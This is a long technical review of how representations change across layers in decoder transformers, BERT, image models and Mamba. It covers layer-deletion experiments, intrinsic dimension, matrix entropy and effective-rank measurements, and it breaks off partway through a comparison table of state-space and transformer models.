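# Do depth-wise processing stages hold beyond decoder-only transformers?

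## The stages reported in decoder-only language models and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a prediction about text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the input into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "circumnavigate" takes several. The model stores a learned vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. The vectors for the input tokens pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and many models with about seven billion parameters have 32. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding turns each vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

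Most language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of weights over other tokens, which sum to one, and takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed output vector scaled by its activation.

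Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Some models, such as the Pythia family, compute the two parts in parallel and add both. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Because each layer adds to this sum, an experimenter can remove a layer and the network will still run, though perhaps badly.

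Most language models are trained with one of two objectives. In autoregressive training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Models of this kind are called decoder-only and include GPT-2, Llama and the models behind most chatbots. In masked training, developers hide some of the tokens and train the model to restore them from the context on both sides. The best-known example is the encoder BERT. The two objectives require different changes in the residual stream. In a decoder, the vector at each position starts as a description of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, while in an encoder, the vector at a hidden position starts as a placeholder and ends as a prediction of the token at that same position.

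A layer profile is a measurement plotted against depth. In decoder-only models, many of these profiles bend at similar depths, and early, middle and late layers seem to do different work. Most of the terms for describing this division come from the two studies below, one based on damaging trained models and the other on measuring the geometry of their representations.

### Deleting and swapping layers

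Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 trained decoders from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. Working one layer at a time and without retraining, they either deleted a layer or swapped it with the next. To delete a layer, they set its contribution to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. To swap layers, they ran layer ℓ+1 before layer ℓ. They then fed the altered model a million tokens of text from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and compared its output with the intact model's.

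Their main yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part. They also counted how often the damaged and the intact model had the same token as their top guess.

Across these interventions the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, but the damage varied greatly with depth. Deleting or swapping the first layer made the output distribution nearly flat over the vocabulary in every model, regardless of size or family. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Most of the layers in between could be deleted individually with little loss. Scores on the HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA benchmarks followed the same pattern.

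Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers' operations hardly matters. A finer comparison in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL supports this for part of the network. When Lad and colleagues moved an MLP from roughly the second quarter of the network one place earlier, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. From about the halfway point on, MLPs kept producing their own usual output even when moved, and it overlapped little with their neighbours' output.

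*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open-source models examined. If layer 15 normally cancels much of what layer 14 writes, deleting layer 14 may change the output little even though layer 14 was doing a lot. The middle layers' robustness to deletion could therefore reflect redundancy or cancellation, and deletion experiments alone cannot distinguish the two.

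### Four stages and their signatures

Lad and colleagues proposed that a decoder works through four stages, based on the uneven damage and several other measurements. They found blocks of mutually similar layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares two layers' representations of the same inputs. If X and Y hold the two sets of vectors, with one row per input and each column centred on zero, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score equals 1 when one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

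Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which the model joins word pieces into a representation of the whole word or name. The sign of this stage is that attention heads in early layers put most of their weight on the few tokens just before the current one, a bias that weakens with depth. Some heads specialise. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece, and does nothing comparable on a control set of unrelated tokens. Deleting the first layer has a catastrophic effect, but this is weaker evidence for detokenization than it may look. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding table that converts raw token vectors into the form all later layers expect, so removing it would wreck the model even if no word pieces needed joining.

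Next comes feature engineering, in which middle layers build up properties of the token in its context. The evidence here comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's vectors, in the simplest case

ŷ = softmax(W h + b),

with W and b learned from labelled examples while the language model stays frozen. High accuracy on examples held back from training shows that the property is present in the vector in an easily readable form. It does not show that the model uses the property. Lad and colleagues probed for word meaning with a task called Word-in-Context, where the classifier has to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, in every model family. The effect is consistent but not large. The plotted accuracies lie between roughly 52 and 64 per cent on a task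 where guessing gives 50.

At that depth the model has hardly begun to settle on a next token, as far as one can tell from the logit lens. This technique takes the residual stream after layer ℓ and applies the model's own output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a provisional prediction for each layer. Its entropy, −Σ p_ℓ(x) ln p_ℓ(x), measures how widely the probability is spread, and its KL divergence from the final output measures how far the model still has to go. Lad and colleagues found both high through the early and middle layers. (One sentence of the preprint has the early divergence as low, apparently a slip, since the account that follows describes it falling from the midpoint on.) The lens has a built-in weakness as well: it assumes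 that middle layers already write in the format that the output matrix reads. A flat provisional prediction may mean that the model has no candidate yet, or that it holds one in some other format.

From about the midpoint, the entropy and the divergence fall steadily. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to make small contributions to the same outcome. They identified these neurons from the weights alone, by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A neuron with effects near zero for most tokens is a prediction neuron if its effects on a few tokens are strongly positive, and a suppression neuron if they are strongly negative. In all 16 models, prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85 per cent of the depth. The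 divergence from the final output drops fastest where their density rises. The strongest Phi models have nearly 15 per cent prediction neurons and 25 per cent suppression neurons per layer, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia.

To check that such neurons work as a group, the same team trained probes on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on single suppression neurons did about as well as the model's own top guess. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than those on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model. The test covered only one suffix, but the results are consistent with the model combining contributions from many neurons.

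The last stage covers roughly the final tenth of the layers. Prediction neurons become rarer there, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the MLP outputs grow to their largest size. The provisional prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues named this stage residual sharpening, meaning the removal of leftover features and unlikely candidates so that the distribution narrows to a few tokens. They tested this by running each layer in a block of five consecutive layers twice, with the block at different positions in the network. Doubling layers in the later half consistently lowered the entropy of the final output relative to the unmodified model; doubling earlier layers did not do so consistently. Benchmark scores also improved when the doubled block was at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth. This experiment comes closest in the study to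 directly testing a stage's function, because repeating layers that supposedly narrow the distribution did narrow it further.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* renames the last stage residual calibration and calls the four stages a hypothesis, where the preprint called them a framework. The new name makes a somewhat different claim, because sharpening always narrows the output distribution, whereas calibration brings confidence into line with accuracy and could in principle widen it. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) independently supports the calibration reading. It tracked confidence and accuracy through the layers of Phi-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, mainly on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and found a phase in the later layers where confidence keeps changing after accuracy has levelled off. The final layers therefore seem to adjust the model's confidence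 separately from its choice of answer. In what follows, "late sharpening" means only the observable narrowing of the output distribution in the last layers.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate. Two stages can share a layer, and the curves are averages over many tokens. An individual token may take a different path; for example, a token that is already a complete word has no other word pieces to join.

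### The peak in intrinsic dimension

The other main study looks only at the geometry of a model's representations, without damaging the model. If a model reads ten thousand different texts and we take one vector per text from a given layer, the vectors form a cloud of ten thousand points. In a model of ordinary size, each point has 4,096 coordinates, but the cloud does not fill that space. Its intrinsic dimension (ID) is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is still two-dimensional, even though it sits in a three-dimensional room.

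A common way to estimate it is TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Call these r₁ and r₂, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the number within radius r grows as r^d, where d is the dimension. Given that the second neighbour lies at distance r₂, the chance that the first lies closer than r₂/x is therefore x^(−d). So μ has the probability density

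f(μ) = d · μ^(−(d+1)), for μ ≥ 1,

and the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ,

with the sum running over all N points. In one dimension the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7 per cent further. High ID thus shows up as neighbours at almost equal distances.

TwoNN estimates dimension at the smallest scale, where noise can be mistaken for extra dimensions. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) therefore used GRIDE, a generalisation that compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours and is equivalent to TwoNN when k = 1. For each model and corpus, they tried a range of k and chose a value where the estimate stopped changing, often around 32. Halving or doubling k preserved the shape of the curves.

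Their models were OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, in five batches of 10,000, from each of three corpora (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile). They represented each sequence by the vector of its last token, the only position in a decoder that can hold information about the whole sequence. The estimated ID was on the order of tens. In four of the five models it began to climb around layer 6 or 7, reached a clear peak and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models showed a second rise near the end, which was usually lower than the first and matched it only in OLMo. Results were very similar with sequences of 128 tokens, which the researchers tried in two models, and in a smaller and a larger Pythia.

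Two controls link the peak to learning and to language. In Pythia's published training snapshots, the ID grows and the profile becomes more peaked as training goes on, and an untrained model has no peak. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, ID in the trained models stayed low through all the layers. The extra dimensions may come from what the layers compute about the input. Shuffled text would then have a low ID, even though it is in one sense more varied than real text, because it gives the layers little to compute.

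The information that can be read from the vectors also changes at the peak. Cheng and colleagues trained small non-linear probes for surface properties (sentence length and which words the sentence contains) and for properties that need some analysis (whether two adjacent words have been swapped, whether a noun or verb has been replaced at random, and whether two clauses are in the wrong order). Sentence length became hard to recover at about the onset of the peak, even in OPT, where the onset is late. Accuracy on the grammatical and semantic tasks reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak and then stayed there. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern. Information about individual words faded before the peak and partly returned after it, presumably because the model was by then forming its prediction of a specific next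 word.

The "abstraction peak" is the range of layers where ID is highest and after which abstract properties are easy to read out. This pattern agrees only in part with the word-sense probe of Lad and colleagues, whose accuracy fell again in the later layers. The probes differ in type and target. The word-sense probe uses a linear classifier to read the sense of a particular word from that word's own position, while the other probe reads properties of a whole sequence from its last token, where the information may be more useful for what comes next.

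A further measurement asks whether two layers place the same texts close together. Information imbalance takes each text's nearest neighbour in space A and looks up how that neighbour ranks, by distance, in space B:

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r^B,

where r^B is that rank and the sum runs over all N texts. It is near 0 if A's neighbourhoods predict B's and near 1 if they are uninformative. Measured from each layer back to the first, Δ has a peak of its own that largely overlaps the ID peak, so texts that are neighbours there were not neighbours at the input. Between different models, by contrast, layers at the ID peak predict each other's neighbourhoods well. Five networks with different training runs, and partly different training data, seem to arrive at a similar arrangement of texts at this point.

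Cheng and colleagues also found that an earlier onset goes with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and average surprisal, p = 0.01), while the height of the peak correlates only marginally with surprisal (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations are computed from fifteen points (five models on three corpora), and points from the same model are not independent. The whole study is correlational, and Cheng and colleagues name layer removal and forced changes in dimension as the experiments that would establish a cause.

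Both studies include Pythia 6.9B, so their descriptions can be compared within one network. The ID peak spans relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6 (layer number divided by total layers). That range covers most of the feature-engineering stage and extends slightly past the midpoint, where the provisional predictions start to narrow.

### Matrix entropy and effective rank

Other researchers describe the middle layers in nearly opposite terms, as a place where representations collapse onto a few directions. They usually measure something else. Take a single text of T tokens and stack the vectors from one layer into a matrix Z with T rows. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the strength of the matrix along a set of perpendicular directions, and σᵢ² is the total squared length of the rows along direction i. Matrix entropy treats the squared values as shares of a whole:

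pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ², H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is zero if all the vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum when every direction is equally strong. In many decoders, H falls in the middle layers and then rises, a shape known as the compression valley.

The same layer can show both an ID peak and a compression valley because the two measures use different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues measured ID across many texts, using only the last token's vector from each. Matrix entropy, H, is computed from all the token vectors of a single text. Suppose that at layer 12 the first token of every text has a vector hundreds of times longer than the rest, as happens in models with massive activations. One direction then dominates each text's matrix, so H is close to zero. ID can still be as high as before, because the first tokens' vectors are not used to compute it.

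ID and matrix entropy can diverge on the same set of vectors. Adding the same very long vector to every point leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the ID doesn't change either. But the matrix gains one very large singular value and its entropy collapses, unless the researcher first subtracts the mean. Conversely, a thin curve that winds through a hundred dimensions has an ID of 1, since one number gives a position along it, but its matrix entropy can be high. This is because ID is a local measure that follows the curve's bends, while matrix entropy is a global measure that captures only straight directions.

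Effective rank looks like a simple restatement of matrix entropy, and it differs in one detail that matters a great deal. It uses the singular values themselves, not their squares, and takes the exponential so that the answer reads as a number of directions:

qᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ, effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

If a layer's matrix has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1, the values sum to 199. The large direction has a share of about 0.50 and each small one about 0.005. The entropy of these shares is 2.98, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 20. If the values are squared first, they sum to 10,099, the large direction's share rises to 0.99, the entropy drops to 0.10, and the effective rank is about 1.1. Papers that differ only in whether they square the values could therefore accurately report that the same layer uses about twenty directions or that it has collapsed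 to one.

The two versions also differ when the largest value is less extreme. With a largest value of 10 instead of 100, the plain version gives about 88 and the squared version about 20. If the dominant value grows from 10 to 100 over several layers, both measures therefore fall, but by different amounts: the plain version drops from 88 to 20 and the squared version from 20 to almost 1. If the dominant direction comes from a single token, deleting that token's row can bring both figures back to about 99. Differences in depth or height between architectures are meaningful only if the measurements use the same formula, the same treatment of the mean and the same choice of tokens.

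### Three candidate causes

Every model in these two studies is a decoder-only transformer with a residual stream and at least a dozen layers, trained to predict the next token. The stages could come from any of these features, and further measurements on the same kind of model cannot determine which.

The next-token objective is the most natural explanation for the late stages. Each vector starts as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, so the conversion has to happen somewhere along the way, and the prediction has to become settled at some layer. If the objective is responsible, state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size running state but also predict the next token, should have much the same profile as transformers. Encoders with masked training should differ from decoders, especially in the late layers, even when the layers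 have the same design. The cleanest test is to train one network twice, changing only the objective, which should produce different profiles.

Lad and colleagues lean towards the residual architecture as the explanation for robustness. Because each layer only adds to a shared sum, training can build many short, parallel paths to the same output, and losing one has little effect. If this is right, the middle layers of any network with residual connections should tolerate deletion and swapping, whether it handles text, images or proteins and whatever its objective, while networks without such connections should break under the same changes. Parallel paths explain much less about the order of the stages, such as why word pieces come together early and the distribution narrows late.

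Depth itself is the least specific possible explanation for the stages. In any long chain of transformations, early steps are close to the input and late steps are close to the output, and complex properties can only be computed after the simple ones. If depth alone explains the stages, they should appear at similar relative depths in every sufficiently deep trained network, and merge or vanish in shallow ones. Transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly can test this, because no repetition has its own weights to specialise. Stages that unfolded across the repetitions would suggest that they depend on the number of steps.

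Results from decoders already put some limits on this last idea. An untrained Pythia has the same layers and residual stream as a trained one but no ID peak, and a trained Pythia shows no comparable peak on shuffled text. Depth and architecture can therefore be at most part of the cause of the abstraction peak, which also depends on learning and structured input. A strict version of the depth account also has trouble explaining why OPT's peak starts about ten layers later than those of the other four models, since all five have 32 layers and the same width.

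## One set of measurements on a decoder, an encoder, a state-space model and seven image models

Lad et al. and Cheng et al. studied only decoders. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin et al. (2025) applied a single set of measures to decoders, an encoder, a state-space model and a group of image models. They concluded that autoregressive training causes representations to compress at mid-depth, whether the model processes text or images. This claim rests on comparing models that other groups had trained for other purposes, and much of the later work tests it.

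### Models, tasks and measures

The three language models at the centre of the study are Pythia 410M, a decoder; BERT-base, an encoder with masked training; and Mamba 370M, a state-space model. In place of attention, Mamba keeps a running state s, which each new input x updates:

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C sₜ + D xₜ,

where A, B, C and D are matrices and y is the output at that position. Mamba and Pythia thus share an objective and differ in architecture. Skean and colleagues also tested Llama 3 and LLM2Vec, a family of models that other researchers made from Llama 3 by letting every token attend in both directions and training further, to get better text embeddings.

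An embedding here is a single vector that represents a whole text. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) scores embeddings on practical tasks. Skean and colleagues used 32 of these tasks: ten in classification, nine in sentence similarity, six in clustering, four in reranking search results and three in deciding whether two texts match. They took embeddings from every layer and scored each layer separately.

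They then ran Wikipedia text through the models and computed several quantities per layer. Prompt entropy is the matrix entropy H defined earlier, taken over the token vectors of one text and normalised. Dataset entropy uses the same formula on a matrix with one row per text, each row being the average of that text's token vectors. The two can disagree: if every text's tokens collapse onto a line, but a different line for each text, prompt entropy is low and dataset entropy high. Curvature treats the token vectors z₁, …, z_L as a path and averages the angle at which it turns,

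C = 1/(L−2) · Σ arccos( vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) ), with vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ.

The remaining measures concern invariance, which is how little a representation changes when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Skean and colleagues made corrupted copies of each text by splitting words, altering characters at random and imitating typing errors, then compared the copies. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when copies of the same text are easy to match. DiME compares true pairs of copies with random pairs, and LiDAR measures how tightly copies of one text cluster relative to the spread between texts.

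### The best layer is rarely the last

In all the language architectures, at least one earlier layer outperformed the last on nearly every task. Skean and colleagues report an average gain of 2 to 16 per cent, with the best layer often near the middle. They give exact average scores for two models. Pythia 410M scored 45.5 with its last layer and 52.0 with its best, while LLM2Vec 8B scored 63.9 with its last and 66.3 with its best.

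*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work without BERT or image models, reported a smaller gain for Pythia 410M, from 49.8 to 53.3, and a gain from 46.9 to 50.9 for Mamba 130M. Another layer beat the last one in 96.6 per cent of tasks for Pythia and in all of them for Mamba. These percentages carry little information, because Pythia 410M has 24 layers, and if all of them were equally good and differed only by noise, the last would still miss first place about 96 per cent of the time. For the same reason, part of the average gain comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores.

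A better test is to pick the layer without using labels. When Skean and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest DiME for each task, Pythia scored 48.5, three points above its last layer and about halfway to the score from the best possible choice. So earlier layers in Pythia do have an advantage, though it is smaller than the headline figure. It is odd that choosing the lowest DiME works, because a high DiME is supposed to indicate invariance, which their theory treats as part of what makes a representation good.

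### Entropy profiles of the three language models

Pythia's prompt entropy has a deep compression valley, which develops during training. Across checkpoints of Pythia 410M from the first training step to the last (143,000), entropy in the middle layers falls steadily, while the earliest layers soon stop changing. The valley is also deeper in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to one billion parameters. BERT's entropy stays high in every layer. Skean and colleagues attribute this to BERT's bidirectional attention, which covers the whole input at once and so reduces the need to discard information.

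Mamba's profile is harder to establish because the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text describes Mamba's curves as flatter and more uniform than those of the other two models, with neither BERT's high entropy nor Pythia's deep valley. But the caption of the main comparison describes both Mamba and Pythia as showing "pronounced changes" and only BERT as stable. An appendix caption for the same Pythia and Mamba models (410M and 370M) describes Mamba as stable, as do the text and caption of the December 2024 version. The main comparison's caption also appears word for word under a plot of only Pythia models, so it is probably a copying error. A flat profile is therefore better supported, at least for entropy. One small model can't show whether state-space models in general lack the valley, but later measurements cover more of them.

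In the 2024 version, the entropies of individual texts in the middle layers of the transformers formed two clusters, most clearly on a set of medical questions and answers. Mamba had no such split. Skean and colleagues found that the clusters did not differ in text length, difficulty or overlap with the training data. A moderate average for a middle layer may therefore describe a mixture of strongly compressed and barely compressed texts.

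### Where in the layer the compression appears

Skean and colleagues also measured compression at each step inside a transformer layer. Compression was mild in the outputs of attention and of the MLP before the model adds them to the residual stream, but pronounced after the addition. They concluded that residual connections drive the valley.

The collapse appears in the running sum, not in what any single layer writes. The normalised copy of the stream that feeds into attention is also only mildly compressed. Normalisation brings every token's vector to roughly the same length, so if compression mostly disappears at that step, the likely cause is that a few vectors are far longer than the rest, not that all the vectors point the same way. This fits *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which traces the valley to massive activations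 on the first token.

Residual addition can't be sufficient on its own, since BERT and Mamba also have residual connections. But BERT normalises after each addition, so the vectors it passes on have similar lengths, while Pythia normalises only the copy fed to each sublayer and lets the sum grow. That difference alone might keep BERT's entropy high, regardless of its training objective.

The paper's text describes the sub-layer measurement as entropy, but the plot shows effective rank. Effective rank is at least exp(H), as the earlier example with one dominant singular value shows (effective rank is about 20 and exp(H) about 1.1), but one of the paper's theorems states that it is at most exp(H). The proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which can happen only when a single value is non-zero. These errors don't affect the measured curves, but a drop in effective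 rank after the residual addition probably understates the drop in matrix entropy.

### The image models

Image models can be used to test the effect of the training objective outside language, because researchers train similar transformers on images in many different ways. Each model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The original comparison covered five models. ViT learns from labelled images. BEiT and MAE, the counterparts of BERT, learn to fill in hidden patches. DINOv2 learns to produce similar representations for altered views of the same image. AIM predicts each patch from the ones before it, row by row, as a language model predicts words. The final version of the paper adds CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and AIMv2, a successor to AIM that predicts text as well as patches.

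Skean and colleagues trained a classifier called an attention probe on every layer of each model. The probe learns how much weight to give each patch, mixes the patches into one vector and classifies the result. The images came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet according to the caption, but from the full 1,000-class set according to the main text.

In six of the seven models, ViT, BEiT, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and AIMv2, accuracy rose through the last layer. Only AIM peaked earlier, and it also had an entropy valley like Pythia's. AIMv2 had the valley without the early peak, which Skean and colleagues tentatively attributed to its additional text task. Dataset entropy rose steadily in most of the non-autoregressive models, but BEiT had a substantial dip in the middle. From this they inferred that autoregression matters more than the type of data. In slides for a July 2025 conference talk, they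 made a stronger claim: "Autoregressive training creates beneficial bottlenecks across modalities". The word "beneficial" fits AIMv2 poorly, since its valley brought no gain in the middle layers.

AIM differs from the other models in more than its objective. Skean and colleagues describe all seven as having the same 24-layer architecture, ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. But the smallest AIM in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) has 24 layers and 600 million parameters, because its layers are wider. It was trained on a mix of two billion web images and ImageNet. During training, a randomly chosen number of opening patches could attend to one another in both directions, so its attention was not strictly causal.

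AIM's training setup also complicates the comparison of depths. El-Nouby and colleagues placed twelve more MLP blocks between the last transformer layer and the pixel prediction to keep the transformer's features from becoming too specialised in predicting pixels, and discarded the blocks afterwards. Layer 24 was therefore not the end of the network that made the predictions, whereas Pythia's last layer feeds almost directly into the unembedding. El-Nouby and colleagues themselves found AIM's best features about two-thirds of the way up, with no sharp decline after that.

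The result for BEiT depends on the probe. In *BEiT*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) tested their model with a linear classifier and found that the best layer was the 9th of 12 in the base version and the 14th of 24 in the large one. A masked image model can therefore peak well before its last layer, as the one autoregressive image model did. An attention probe may hide the decline after the peak because it can select the patches that still carry useful information.

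### Compression and embedding quality come apart

Skean and colleagues attribute both the entropy valley and the strong middle layers to one process, in which the model discards noise and keeps what matters. In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy and average task score have a distance correlation of 0.81 across layers, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 strong dependence. But this figure comes from about two dozen layers of one model, and any two smooth curves that both bend near the middle will correlate strongly.

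The link between entropy and performance does not hold in other models. BERT's best layer comes before its last, although its entropy never falls much, and AIMv2 has the entropy valley but performs best at the end of the network. In LLM2Vec 8B, choosing the layer with the lowest dataset entropy for each task gives an average of 50.4, 13.5 points worse than using the last layer. The same rule improves Pythia's score by 2.6 points.

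The 2024 version also compares entropy with accuracy across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Llama 3 8B, subjects with lower entropy in the middle layers tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). Mamba2 8B showed no such relation, but it scored 26.8 per cent where guessing gives 25, so it had hardly any above-chance accuracy that could correlate with entropy.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, question the link even in decoders. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models with triplets of sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When they averaged token vectors over each sentence,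 success often dipped at mid-depth and recovered later. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped at about 40 to 60 per cent of depth, where entropy was lowest or had begun to rise again. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last.

Both groups advise against using the final layer by default, but they disagree about the middle layers. They tested different models, and Rizwan and colleagues' models are mostly newer and larger than Pythia 410M, so the best layer may simply vary between decoders. In one of their models, a version of Gemma 3 converted to full two-way attention, embedding quality dipped at mid-depth while entropy stayed roughly constant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression causes either good or bad embeddings.

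### What the comparison can say about the objective

BERT and Pythia differ in training objective, attention mask, training data, tokenizer, placement of normalisation and size. Size matters here because Skean and colleagues found that the valley deepens in larger Pythia models, and BERT-base, at 110 million parameters, is about a quarter as large as Pythia 410M. Masked training could explain the lack of compression in BERT, but two-way attention, normalisation or a smaller network could explain it equally well.

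Pythia and Mamba make a cleaner comparison because they are similar in size, were both trained on the Pile, and both predict the next token. If next-token training were enough to produce the valley, Mamba should have a deep one, but the better-supported reading is that it does not. The valley may still require next-token training, along with attention or something else in the transformer. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) also suggests that architecture matters. In a language model whose layers narrow towards the middle, entropy stayed well above the near-zero level reached in a constant-width baseline.

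The amount of compression also depends on what a model learns from, even when the attention mask stays the same. Both LLM2Vec models are fine-tuned from Llama 3 and use two-way attention, but the one with only unsupervised training has higher prompt entropy than the original Llama 3, while the one with supervised training has lower entropy. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and worked reasoning, has higher entropy than Qwen 2.5, although both are autoregressive.

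The final version of *Layer by Layer* calls the valley "a byproduct of pretraining", but still names autoregression as the driving factor and, in the sub-layer analysis, residual connections. These explanations are compatible if the training objective creates pressure to compress and the effect builds up in the residual stream. Comparing finished models can't establish this. Testing it requires two networks that differ only in their objective, such as the 160-million-parameter autoregressive and diffusion models that Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) trained for *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*.

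## Layer measurements on state-space and hybrid models

Like decoder-only transformers, Mamba is deep, has a residual stream and is trained to predict the next token, but it has no attention. Any stage that appears in Mamba therefore does not need attention, while a missing stage may depend on it. Since Skean and colleagues' work, researchers have measured larger Mamba models, newer recurrent designs, and hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers.

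### How a Mamba block updates the residual stream

A Mamba model has no separate attention and MLP parts. It repeats a single kind of block, which moves information between positions and also transforms each position. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, set out the steps. For a token with residual vector h, the block computes

a = W_a h, g = SiLU(W_g h),

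x = SiLU(Conv(a)), y = SSM(x),

h_next = h + W_o (y ⊙ g),

where SiLU is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The convolution, Conv, mixes the current token with the few just before it. SSM is the running state described earlier, which can carry information from the start of the text. In Mamba, what enters and leaves this state depends on the current token. The gate g scales the result, and only the last step changes the residual stream.

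Because each Mamba block combines the roles of a transformer's attention and MLP sublayers, Mamba models have about twice as many layers as comparable transformers. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, so comparisons between them have to use relative depth.

Although Mamba has no attention, researchers can calculate how strongly position t draws on an earlier position j. In Mamba-2 this "hidden attention" weight is

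T(t, j) = Δⱼ · ⟨cₜ, bⱼ⟩ · fⱼ₊₁ · … · fₜ,

where Δⱼ and bⱼ set how token j enters the state, cₜ sets how token t reads it, and each f is the fraction of the state that survives one step. Attention weights sum to one, but these need not.

The code for a Mamba block returns two things, the block's own output and the residual stream as it was before that output was added. The true stream is their sum, so it is easy to read the stream one block too early by using only the second. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that this gives a vector that differs from the true one by 31 per cent of its length in mid-network and by over 90 per cent at either end. Claims about the first and last layers are therefore the most vulnerable to this mistake.

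### Mamba compresses at the end

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, which covers six transformers, six hybrids and nine attention-free models. They call the attention-free models SSMs, although some are other kinds of linear recurrence. Each model processed 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets. At every layer, they computed the effective rank of a text's token vectors and divided it by its largest possible value, so 1 means the vectors use every direction equally.

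On average, rank peaked at 0.493 in the SSMs and 0.476 in the transformers. This gap is tiny next to the spread within each family (0.371 to 0.606 for the SSMs), and it reverses on one of the seven datasets. At the output, transformers kept 87.3 per cent of their peak rank and SSMs 55.2 per cent, a much larger difference that holds on all seven.

| Model | Type | Peak rank | Final rank | Share kept |
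|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | transformer | 0.525 | 0.486 | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | transformer | 0.571 | 0.372 | 63.2% |
| Mamba-2.8B | SSM | 0.606 | 0.186 | 30.1% |
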